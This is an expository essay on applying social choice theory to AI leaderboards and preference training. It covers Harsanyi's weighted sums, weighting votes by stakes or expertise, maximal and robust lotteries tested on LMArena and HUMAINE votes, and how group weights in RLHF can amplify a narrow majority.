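All the schemes so far produce a weighted sum. The best-known argument for that form comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who set it out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the usual rules for choice under risk. A number called a utility then describes how good each outcome is for that person, and the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their chances. Suppose that society's ranking follows the same rules, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum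 of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

W = a_1 × U_1 + a_2 × U_2 + ... + a_n × U_n

By the last assumption, the social value of a prospect depends only on the list of its values to individuals. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person values the toss at the average of the two, and so does society. The formula for social value must therefore turn the average of any two lists into the average of their social values, so it has to be linear, which means a weighted sum.

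*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify training an AI model towards a weighted sum of people's utilities. The paper's formulas take the weights as given, and the theorem doesn't determine them. On the assumptions above, it doesn't even rule out negative weights. Ruling them out requires the further assumption that society prefers whatever everyone prefers.

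Equal weights don't determine which model wins, because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, and Ben's is 0 for A and 1 for B. With equal weights, the models tie. But Ben's preferences could equally be written as 0 and 10, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and then B wins by 10 to 1. To weight Ana and Ben equally, someone must first decide how large Ben's unit is compared with Ana's.

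An obvious remedy is to scale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. This assumes that a person who barely cares gains as much from winning as a person whose job depends on the choice. It also makes influence depend on the list of options. If the list contains only A and B, and Ana prefers A, her utilities are 1 for A and 0 for B. If a third model is added, and for her the gap between B and that model is nine times the gap between A and B, her utilities become 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for the third model. Her influence on the choice between A and B falls by 90%, although her view of those two models hasn't changed.

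Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by using as a common unit the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Most of us make such comparisons in ordinary life, for example when we give up a seat to someone on crutches. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if we knew enough facts about individuals, and that otherwise they depend on value judgements.

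Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that pairwise votes don't record how strong a preference is, or whether the voter was thinking of personal taste or the public good. Asking for ratings would help, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person honestly rates an answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6, for an average of 5. By reporting 0 instead, the first person pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. Using the median would remove this incentive, since it stays at 6 either way, but the median ignores how far apart the ratings are.

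### Weighting by how much people are affected

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, rather than how strongly they say they feel about it. Under this principle, equal votes are correct when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue, equal votes disrespect the people with the most to lose.

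They support this with a theorem. Let I_i(x) measure how well person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that can give extra value to gains for people who are badly off. In a vote between x and y, person i's ballot has the weight

|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|

If each vote is weighted by how much the voter gains or loses, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total of f(I_i) always wins. This is because the difference in weight between the two sides equals the difference between the two totals. Suppose two people each gain 1 from choosing model A and a third loses 5. A wins by two votes to one when votes are equal, but B wins by 5 to 2 when votes are weighted by stakes. This weighting also rules out cycles, since every option has a single total.

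Even someone who knows the stakes still needs a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. A hospital choosing a chatbot knows that the choice matters more to patients with chronic illnesses than to visitors who need directions, but it still has to ask the patients which model they find better.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends a similar rule by arguing that people should control their own lives. In its example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. If votes are equal, all three proposals fail and everyone loses on the issue they care about most, whereas all three pass if votes are weighted by stakes.

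Angell and Huseby argue that the amount of money at stake doesn't determine the strength of an interest, so the rich wouldn't gain votes just because they have more property for a decision to affect. A billionaire's investment may matter less than the site on which a poor community's way of life depends. By the same reasoning, a company that sends a model a million routine requests a day doesn't automatically have a larger stake than one person asking about a dangerous drug interaction.

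Angell and Huseby also discuss a rival proposal by the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they wish. A vote in a powerful country would use up more of a person's total than a vote in a weak one. Angell and Huseby object that if an Australian decision affected two people equally, the one who already votes in France would get less say over it than the one who already votes in Sweden. Still, a fixed total would be practical for a leaderboard, because people could use their votes on the topics that matter to them and nobody would have to estimate their stakes.

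Estimating stakes is the weakest part of this approach. In the table, A lost under this scheme only because of the invented assumption that the choice affects older users twice as much. If the true ratio were 1.2, the younger group's weight would be 0.65/(0.65 + 0.35 × 1.2) = 0.61, and A would win. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a general guide and don't expect exact measurement. The principle is therefore most useful when the difference in stakes is too large to dispute, and least useful in a close race between models.

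### Expertise

Some comparisons have a right answer. For example, if two models write code for the same task and one program fails, a programmer is more likely to notice than someone who doesn't program. Conitzer and colleagues accept that developers might reasonably give more weight to experienced raters, or less to raters who influence one another.

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that when independent judges choose between two possible answers to a question, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1 - p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and an amateur who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. It would take six amateurs who agree with each other to outweigh the expert.

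This argument fails when people want different things. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes each. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject the idea because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to speak for other people's interests. They think experts should influence others by giving persuasive reasons during the discussion, then have one vote like everyone else. They allow an exception when people have the same interests and differ only in what they know.

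That exception covers much of what people ask AI models to do, such as fixing code, checking a proof or summarising a contract. It doesn't cover the tone of a condolence letter or the treatment of a political dispute. A developer could therefore use expert weights for training data on the first kind of task and equal weights for the second. If a task combines the two, an expert could check the facts in each answer and show the findings to ordinary raters before they vote.

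### Extra weight for disadvantaged groups

Gabriel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who one will turn out to be. People in that position might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. Gabriel writes that the strongest form of the resulting principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the people who are worst off. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that just AI systems need particular attention to their effect on the worst-off.

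Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem can express a milder version through the function f. If f is the square root, raising a well-off person's situation from 81 to 100 counts as a gain of 1 (from 9 to 10), and so does raising a badly-off person's situation from 4 to 9 (from 2 to 3). Five units for the badly-off person therefore matter as much as 19 for the well-off person.

Angell and Huseby object to building this priority into votes. People with extra votes might use them for options that leave them worse off, which would defeat the scheme's purpose. The scheme also commits everyone to one theory of justice before they can vote on it. They also argue that a poor person whom a decision barely affects could outweigh a rich person whose whole life depends on it. The last objection applies more to a simple bonus for poverty than to the theorem, in which someone who barely gains or loses usually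 has very little weight, however poor.

Demographic group weights are closer to the simple bonus, because they raise the influence of every member of a group, including those who are well off. They also help the model that most of the group prefers, which may not be the one its worst-served members prefer. Extra weight is therefore a poor way to choose a general product. It is easier to defend for training data on a subject where a group has suffered known harm, such as disability benefits. A developer who mainly wants to prevent harm to any group could instead use a rule that directly protects the worst-served group.

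### Who decides, and when

Gabriel doubts that anyone will settle such disputes by finding the correct moral theory. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so even a developer who had found the truth would be imposing it on people who were not persuaded. Gabriel therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles and considers three: principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons, principles they would choose behind the veil of ignorance, and principles they endorse through discussion and voting.

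Behind a veil of ignorance, people would not choose weights because those weights favour Google's model or OpenAI's, but they could still disagree about which weights to use. Someone equally likely to be any adult in the country would weight groups by their share of the population, because that person is most likely to prefer the model that most adults prefer. Someone more worried about ending up in a badly served group would want extra protection for that group.

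Voting on the weights can give them public endorsement, which good arguments alone can't. Gabriel distinguishes principles that are justified from principles that people have endorsed, and suggests that powerful AI systems may need that endorsement. Even a sample that matches the census perfectly can lack it. After weighting, HUMAINE's paid participants resemble other adults in age, ethnicity and politics, but nobody chose them as representatives, and people who dislike the result can't vote them out. Conitzer and colleagues mention ways to get closer to real authority, including electing representatives, choosing members of citizens' assemblies by lot, and letting people delegate their say to someone they trust.

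This lack of legitimacy counts against every scheme, including an unweighted pool, although developers sometimes treat it as a reason to leave the votes alone. An unweighted pool on Arena gives the most influence to its most frequent visitors, whom nobody elected. Halpern and colleagues point out that pooling everyone's votes in training also hides how the developer has settled the trade-offs between raters' values. Legitimacy matters most when a result shapes a model that millions of people will use, and hardly at all when a firm picks a coding assistant for its own staff.

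Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the votes. Suppose a developer's model is narrowly behind and each alternative weighting has a 20% chance of putting it ahead. If the developer could try ten weightings with independent results, the chance that at least one would put the model ahead would be 1 - 0.8^10, or 89%. The real chance is lower because all ten weightings use the same votes, but it is still well above 20%. A leaderboard's operators can prevent people from choosing weights to favor a model by publishing the eligibility rules, categories, target population and weights before voting begins. They can also report results under other weights, as long as readers know which set was chosen first.

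Publishing the weights early, however, gives voters a new incentive to cheat. In the invented vote, an older person's ballot counts more than nine times as much as a younger person's, so a young supporter of A could multiply their influence by lying about their age. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns more broadly that people may try to manipulate the collective values that AI systems learn from. Fixed weights stop the organiser from adjusting the formula to fit the votes, but preventing voters from lying about their age requires checks on identity and age.

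A leaderboard should review its weights from time to time, because populations, users and values all change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people who rely on personal AI assistants. They found that assistants tied too rigidly to their users' past values could hold those users back as society changed. The leaderboard should set review dates in advance so that nobody can call a review just after an unwelcome result.

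## Rules that protect every group instead of fixing the weights

People can reasonably dispute any set of group weights. Another approach judges each model by its result in the group that likes it least, so nobody has to decide in advance how much each group counts.

### The best worst-group result

The simplest such rule picks the model whose lowest score from any group is highest. In this invented example, two groups compare three models, and each score is a model's average win rate against the other two within one group.

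| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest score | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 |

The rule picks B, but no weighted average would. B scores 0.45 whatever the weights. A scores at least 0.525 if group 1 has at least half the weight, and C does if group 2 has at least half.

B is a sensible choice if everyone has to use the same model, because it spares both groups a model they dislike. But sending each request to A or C by coin toss would do better, with an average score of 0.525 in both groups.

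That is also the lowest winning score that any group weights can produce. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best worst-group score that a mixture can reach always equals this minimum. So a rule that protects the worst-served group still uses group weights, but the votes determine them.

### Voting cycles and maximal lotteries

As an earlier example showed, a model can have the best average win rate even though every group prefers another model to it. Comparing models head to head avoids this, but there may be no model that beats all the others. Suppose three equal groups rank three models in the orders X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so whichever model is chosen, most people would rather have a particular one of the others.

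This is the Condorcet paradox, and it seems to be uncommon in politics. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite a review of 37 studies that found few such cycles in real elections. But leaderboards compare far more options than most elections. In one set of simulations they cite, the chance that some option beat all the others fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when people's rankings are random, a cycle somewhere among the options becomes almost certain as their number grows. But real preferences aren't random, and a cycle among the weaker models doesn't stop one model from beating all the others.

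A maximal lottery handles cycles by giving each model a probability instead of naming one winner. Let p_i be the probability of model i and M_ij its pooled margin over model j. The probabilities form a maximal lottery if, for every rival j,

p_1 × M_1j + p_2 × M_2j + ... ≥ 0

A model drawn from the lottery wins, on average, at least half the votes against any rival. Such a lottery always exists. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1, so chance matters only when no model does. In the X-Y-Z cycle, each model gets a probability of one-third.

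Brandl and colleagues justify maximal lotteries with two requirements. If two populations would choose the same lottery separately, they should also choose it when combined. Adding variants of one model should not change the probabilities of the others. They prove that no rule without chance can meet both requirements, and that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does, given some technical conditions. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof to finite numbers of voters.

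The requirement about variants matters for leaderboards because developers release many similar versions of a model. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, show how copies distort Elo ratings, which use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, Elo ratings predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time. A maximal lottery would choose A however many copies of B there were.

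### Two languages and a sudden change of winner

Maximal lotteries still depend on group weights, because they use pooled margins. Khalaf and colleagues show this with invented votes from English and Spanish speakers. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6 (80% to 20%). Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 0.6, so their preferences form a cycle.

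Let x be the English weight. Both languages give model 1 a margin of 0.6 over model 2, and model 2 a margin of 0.6 over model 3, so those pooled margins never change. Model 1's pooled margin over model 3 is

0.6x - 0.6(1 - x) = 0.6(2x - 1)

If x is above one-half, this margin is positive and model 1 beats both rivals. Below one-half, model 3 beats model 1 and the pooled votes form a cycle. The maximal lottery then has to tie with every model in the cycle:

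- Against model 2, 0.6p_1 - 0.6p_3 = 0, so p_1 = p_3.
- Against model 1, 0.6(1 - 2x)p_3 - 0.6p_2 = 0, so p_2 = (1 - 2x)p_3.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery is

(p_1, p_2, p_3) = (1, 1 - 2x, 1)/(3 - 2x)

At x = 0.4, this gives (1, 0.2, 1)/2.2, or about 45%, 9% and 45%. At x = 0.6, model 1 has 100%. As x rises towards one-half, the lottery approaches an even split between models 1 and 3, but as soon as x passes one-half, model 3 drops out. A tiny change in x at this switching weight therefore moves half of the probability from model 3 to model 1, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

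### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which perform as well as possible under the worst weights in a chosen range. The analyst first picks a reference weight r_k for each group k, such as its share of the votes. A radius ρ between 0 and 1 then sets how much of the total weight may move between groups, so the allowed weights w_k are those for which

1/2 × (sum over groups of |w_k - r_k|) ≤ ρ

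With a radius of 0, only the reference weights count and the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. Increasing the radius to 1 allows any weights, including giving all the weight to one group.

If M_ijk is model i's margin over model j in group k, the lottery's own margin over rival j in that group is

m_jk = sum over models i of p_i × M_ijk

For each possible lottery, the method finds the allowed weights and the rival that together give the lowest pooled margin. It then picks the lottery for which this margin is highest. No lottery can guarantee more than a tie, because a rival could use the same lottery.

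In the two-language example, a reference English weight of 0.6 gives these results:

| Radius | English weights allowed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 47% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 40% |

In the last row, model 2 gets a third of the probability even though both languages prefer model 1 to it, because model 2 beats model 3 among Spanish speakers and model 1 loses to model 3. Spanish speakers would prefer model 3 to model 1 alone in 80% of votes, but they prefer it to the mixture in only 60%. English speakers are worse off with the mixture, because a third of the time they get model 2, which they like less than model 1.

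The reference weights still affect the result. If the reference English weight is 0.4 and the radius stays at 0.2, the robust lottery gives models 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 38%, 6% and 56%, so model 3 is now the most likely choice.

### Computing a robust lottery

A robust lottery is the solution of a linear programme, a problem in which the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Computers solve such problems quickly. The programme maximises the guaranteed margin t by choosing the probabilities p_i and three sets of helper numbers, a_j, b_j and c_jk, subject to

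t ≤ a_j - 2ρ × b_j + (sum over groups of r_k × c_jk), for every rival j

a_j + c_jk ≤ m_jk and -b_j ≤ c_jk ≤ b_j, for every rival j and group k

For each rival j, a_j is a baseline margin, c_jk is group k's difference from that baseline, and b_j is the largest difference in either direction. The probabilities p_i must add up to 1, and no p_i or b_j can be negative. The term 2ρ × b_j lowers the guarantee when a lottery's results vary between groups. With 23 models and four groups, the programme has only 162 unknowns.

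The effect is easiest to see when the radius is small enough that no group's weight can reach 0 or 1. The worst allowed weights then move a share ρ from the group where the lottery does best against a given rival to the group where it does worst. Against that rival, its lowest margin is

(average of m_jk under the reference weights) - ρ × (highest m_jk - lowest m_jk)

Some guarantees of robust lotteries also hold for any radius. If a model is unbeaten in every group, it can't lose a pooled vote under any weights, so choosing it with certainty is a robust lottery. If the model also beats each rival under at least one allowed set of weights, choosing it with certainty is the only robust lottery. If, under all the allowed weights, a model does worse than some other model against every opponent, it gets no probability. Adding weaker copies of a model leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged.

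Robust lotteries lack one of the two properties that Brandl and colleagues used to justify maximal lotteries. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which the same lottery is robust for each of two populations but not for the two combined.

### How large the radius should be

One reason to allow for different weights is that a sample may not contain the groups in their true proportions. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, with K groups and n randomly sampled votes, the radius

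ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) × ln(2/δ))

covers the true proportions with a probability of at least 1 - δ. For four groups, 10,000 votes and 95% confidence, this is 0.020 + 0.027, or about 0.047. With that radius, the lottery's margin under the true proportions is no worse than -4ρ, or -0.19, against any rival. That is a weak guarantee, since it allows a win rate as low as 41%.

The formula covers only errors in the group shares and treats each group's margins as exactly known. It also assumes random sampling, which public voting sites don't use. In the first invented vote between models A and B, people under 35 cast 80% of the votes but made up 30% of adults. A radius around the voters' weights would have to be 0.5 to include the population's weights, and collecting more votes in the same way would not reduce it.

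The radius is therefore mostly a judgement about which populations the result should hold for. Choosing it can be easier than agreeing on exact weights, because people who disagree about them may still agree on a range that includes all their proposals. But a wider range lowers the average result more in order to protect the worst-served group, so people who disagree about that trade-off will also disagree about the radius.

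### Results on LMArena

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 votes that LMArena (now Arena) collected between April and July 2025. The votes covered 23 models and came from the four most common prompt languages. They first measured how often the language groups disagreed by calculating a reversal rate for each pair of models, which is the chance that two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, prefer opposite models. The five most disputed pairs had rates of 42% to 47%. In the most disputed pair, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking to Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the other three groups preferred Gemini.

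These rates are less dramatic than they sound, because they depend on which model each group prefers but not on how strongly. The reported figures follow the formula 2 × s × (1 - s), where s is the share of votes from groups that prefer one of the two models, so the rate is never more than 50%. For the most disputed pair, 54 of the 86 votes were in English, so the rate is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47%. It would be the same if every group had been split almost evenly.

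The samples are also tiny. The Chinese preference in that pair rests on five votes, the Russian on ten and the Polish on 17. If all four groups were evenly divided over a pair, chance would decide which model each appeared to prefer, and English speakers would be on the opposite side from all three other groups one time in eight. With 253 pairs to choose from, some of the most disputed results could easily be due to chance.

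The main comparison uses a radius of 1, which allows any weights. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khalaf and colleagues report that the robust lottery puts a probability of 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% on DeepSeek R1, 27% on an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 7% on Claude Opus 4. The table shows how each lottery performs in each language against its toughest rival.

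| Prompt language | Votes | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Mixture of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

The mixture gains about 15 points in Russian and 11 in Chinese, and loses 3 to 4 points in English and Polish. If each language is weighted by its share of the votes, the average falls by less than one point. Many people would accept that trade if the gains are real.

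The low figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are less certain than they look. Each pair of models had about 14 Russian votes on average, and winning four of 14 gives 28.6%. That figure is also the lowest of the model's 22 results, one for each rival. If a model had a true win rate of 50% against all 22 rivals and 14 votes against each, its lowest result would be 28.6% or less about 87% of the time. With a true win rate of 60%, this would still happen about a third of the time.

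Maximal lotteries computed separately for each language differ widely. Polish speakers have a clear winner, OpenAI's o3. The Russian lottery spreads across seven models and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro only a 3% probability. The English lottery gives Gemini 75%, with most of the rest going to o4 Mini. Some of this variation must be noise, because small samples produce cycles and reversals even when people agree.

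### Tests on held-out votes and HUMAINE

A fairer test measures a lottery on votes that weren't used to choose it. Khalaf and colleagues fitted lotteries to a random 80% of the votes, measured win rates on the remaining 20%, and repeated this 200 times. On LMArena, the maximal lottery's overall win rate was about six percentage points lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to fit it. With a radius of 1, the gap was about two points. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that a mixture of several models depends less on lucky results for any one of them.

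A smaller gap shows that the result is more stable, but not that people like it more. The held-out win rates are better evidence of that. As the radius grew, they rose for the worst-served languages and fell modestly for the best-served ones. So the gains for the worst-served groups did not come only from fitting the lottery to particular votes, although that fitting probably affected their exact sizes in the table above.

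Khalaf and colleagues also compared 15 models on HUMAINE, whose paid voters report their ethnicity, using 14,266 votes from white participants, 4,134 from Black participants, 3,359 from Asian participants and 1,392 from participants of mixed ethnicity. A larger radius again raised the lowest group's held-out win rate and slightly lowered the highest. HUMAINE was a useful check because it groups votes by a trait of the voter, whereas a prompt's language reflects both who is asking and what the model has to be able to do. For example, a model that writes poor Russian will do badly on Russian prompts even if Russian speakers have the same tastes as everyone else.

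Khalaf and colleagues also grouped HUMAINE's voters by politics, using Democrats, Republicans, Independents and supporters of Britain's Labour Party. These groups leave out the Conservatives and all other British parties, so the lottery based on them protects the left in Britain but not the right.

### When a small group decides

Under a worst-group rule, the group with the fewest votes can have the most influence. Suppose a model's true win rate against a rival is 55% in each of five groups, and each group has 25 votes. The model has about a 31% chance of appearing to lose in any given group, and about an 84% chance of appearing to lose in at least one. One apparent loss is enough to change a robust lottery with a radius of 1.

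Reducing the radius limits how much weight a small group can get. Chinese prompts supplied 7% of the LMArena votes, so they could have at most 12% of the weight with a radius of 0.05, but all of it with a radius of 1. Analysts can also merge very small groups or leave them out, as Moondra and colleagues did with groups of fewer than 50 votes, though leaving groups out removes protection from the people most likely to need it.

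Applying partial pooling to the group margins before computing the lottery would be a better remedy, because a group with few votes could then change the result only if its preferences were very different from those of other groups. Khalaf and colleagues note that the method could also allow for uncertainty in the margins. Without partial pooling, allowing for that uncertainty would make the problem worse, because a small group has the widest range of plausible margins and so the lowest worst case.

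Accurate measurement doesn't remove the objection that a small group can hold back everyone else. If 2% of people strongly dislike a model that the other 98% love, a rule with a radius of 1 may select a model that the 2% dislike less, even if the 98% lose most of the benefit. As with other choices of weights, this result is easier to defend when people can't switch to another model.

### The choice of groups

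Protecting every group still requires a list of groups, although robust lotteries avoid the splitting problem that affects equal group weights. With a radius of 1, splitting a group into parts with identical preferences changes nothing, because the lowest result stays the same. Splitting it into parts with different preferences can lower the guarantee but not raise it. A developer could exploit this by proposing a narrowly defined group that dislikes a competitor's model.

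How much groups disagree also depends on how the votes are grouped. In Arena's data, Moondra and colleagues found much larger gaps between models' scores when they grouped votes by language than by task. Some of that is probably noise, since a group could have as few as 50 votes for ranking up to 52 models, but random groups produced smaller gaps. A lottery that protects every type of task could therefore still serve some language groups badly.

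Combining attributes also changes the result. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimated a separate lottery for Arena votes in each combination of language, coding, mathematics and instruction-following. DeepSeek R1's probability was 0% in one of these groups and 100% in another. A robust lottery over languages alone would average such groups together, but protecting every combination would leave very few votes in many groups.

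### One model or a shortlist

"Gemini with a probability of 36%" is an odd answer for most people, who want to know which model to use. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be very controversial in a presidential election, but think they suit decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. They add that the probabilities can stand for shares of time or money. A company could send 36% of its requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and divide the rest among the other three models. At the prices Khalaf and colleagues list, this would cost about $1.60 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini alone. The difference is mostly due to Opus 4, which costs $15. The linear programme can include a limit on the average price.

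Random assignment makes less sense if the company knows which group a user belongs to. The language of a prompt is visible, so the company could use one model for Polish and another for English without having to weight the two groups. Ethnicity and politics are usually unknown when a request arrives, and many people would object to a chatbot that used them to choose a model. A robust lottery is most useful for groups like these, which analysts can measure in a study but a company can't or shouldn't identify when people use the chatbot.

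Khalaf and colleagues summarise the result as a small set of complementary models, which suggests treating the lottery as a shortlist. Readers could try the four models and keep the one they like. People who need a full ranking can use a method from Lanctot and colleagues, which finds the maximal lottery, puts its models in the top tier, removes them and repeats with the rest.

A robust lottery is designed to assign each person a model at random, however, not to serve as a shortlist from which people choose. The LMArena mixture leaves out o3, the clear winner among Polish speakers, because other models raise the lowest win rate more. Which models are included can also depend on the sample. When Khalaf and colleagues refitted the lottery to 200 random samples of the votes, o3 was among the models that gained probability as the radius grew.

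Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for shortlists that doesn't require naming any groups. A list of k models fails if more than 1/k of people prefer the same excluded model to every model on the list. In their example with two opposed camps, the list of the top three models fails because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer the excluded model f to all three.

Haghtalab and colleagues also give a method for building such lists, but they prove only that the dissatisfied share stays below about 16/k for a list of k models. For a list of ten models that limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The method did much better in a simulation with 20 models and invented voters based on Arena's prompt categories. Its lists passed the test at every length, while the Bradley-Terry top five failed unless the voters' preferences varied widely. A leaderboard would have to collect new votes to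 use the method, because it needs several comparisons from each person and chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

Building the portfolios that Moondra and colleagues propose requires no new votes. One of their methods repeatedly adds the model that satisfies the most voters not yet satisfied by the list. They estimate that a list of six models satisfies twice as many voters as the top six in the overall ranking. Each vote compares only two models, so they inferred what a voter would think of the others from the rankings of groups with similar preferences. Nobody has yet asked people to choose from the two lists.

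## Group weights in training data and reward scores

Group weights used in training affect what the finished model writes. Anyone with the votes behind a leaderboard can recompute the leaderboard under new weights in minutes, but trying new weights in training means training the model again.

### Where the weights enter

Preference training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model disagrees with the raters' votes. If rater i has weight v_i, and these weights add up to 1, the total is

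loss = sum over raters of v_i × (average loss on rater i's comparisons)

A group's weight is the sum of its members' weights. In ordinary training every comparison counts equally, so rater i's weight, v_i, is that rater's share of all the comparisons.

Suppose a developer recruits 300 raters under 35 and 700 older ones, matching the adult population in the earlier examples. Each younger rater compares 40 pairs of answers and each older rater compares 10, so the younger group supplies 12,000 of the 19,000 comparisons and has 63% of the weight. The switching weight in the first invented vote was 60%, so if the groups split over answers A and B as they did over models A and B in that vote, A wins despite the representative mix of raters. Dividing each rater's loss by the number of comparisons they supplied would return the younger group's weight to 30%, and B would win. The developer could set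 any other group weights by multiplying each rater's loss by a chosen number.

Less visible steps also change the weights. A rater who scores four answers to one prompt produces six pairs, while one who scores two produces one. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, so a group with 51% of the weight can decide every label on which its members agree. Halpern and colleagues point out that with these majority labels, the result follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win.

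Consistent raters also have more influence, because an inconsistent rater's votes partly cancel each other out. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in a standard model of pooled training, raters can always gain by voting as if their preferences were stronger than they are.

### How training magnifies a narrow majority

When training starts from a model that gives two answers equally often, and pooled raters prefer answer A with probability p, the ideal result of RLHF gives A with probability

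p^β / (p^β + (1 - p)^β)

where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. The next table applies this to the same two age groups.

| Weight of under-35s | Pooled votes for A | A after training, β = 10 | A after training, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 42.5% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 47.5% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.65 | 51.25% | 62% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Raising the younger group's weight from 0.50 to 0.65 moves the pooled vote by less than four percentage points. With β at 50, the same change takes the model from almost never giving A to nearly always giving it. Group weights therefore matter most in training when they are close to the switching weight, where a small error can reverse the model's usual behaviour.

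The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave A only 10% of the time, and A won 55% of the pooled vote with β at 10, training would raise A's share of answers to just 45%. Real training stops short of this ideal result, so the table's percentages show the direction and possible size of the effect but don't predict what a particular model will do.

### What pooled training optimises

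*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the link between RLHF and the Borda count for cases where the reward model's inputs don't include the differences between raters. When the reward scores fit the votes as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answers with the highest average win rates get the highest scores.

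Ranking answers by win rate can harm a minority with a lot at stake. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. The average student gains 0.20 × 10 - 0.80 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the vote is four to one against mentioning it. If low-income students are 20% of the population, they would still be outvoted even if the raters matched the population.

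*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which pooled training favours an answer that nobody strongly wants. Three groups of equal size compare summaries of different lengths. The table shows each group's rewards and the average win rates calculated from them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Average win rate |
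|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary beats the short one in 73.1% of votes in groups 1 and 3 and 4.7% in group 2, for an average of 50.3%. The results against the long summary mirror these, so the average is again 50.3%. The medium summary therefore has the best win rate, but it has the lowest average reward.

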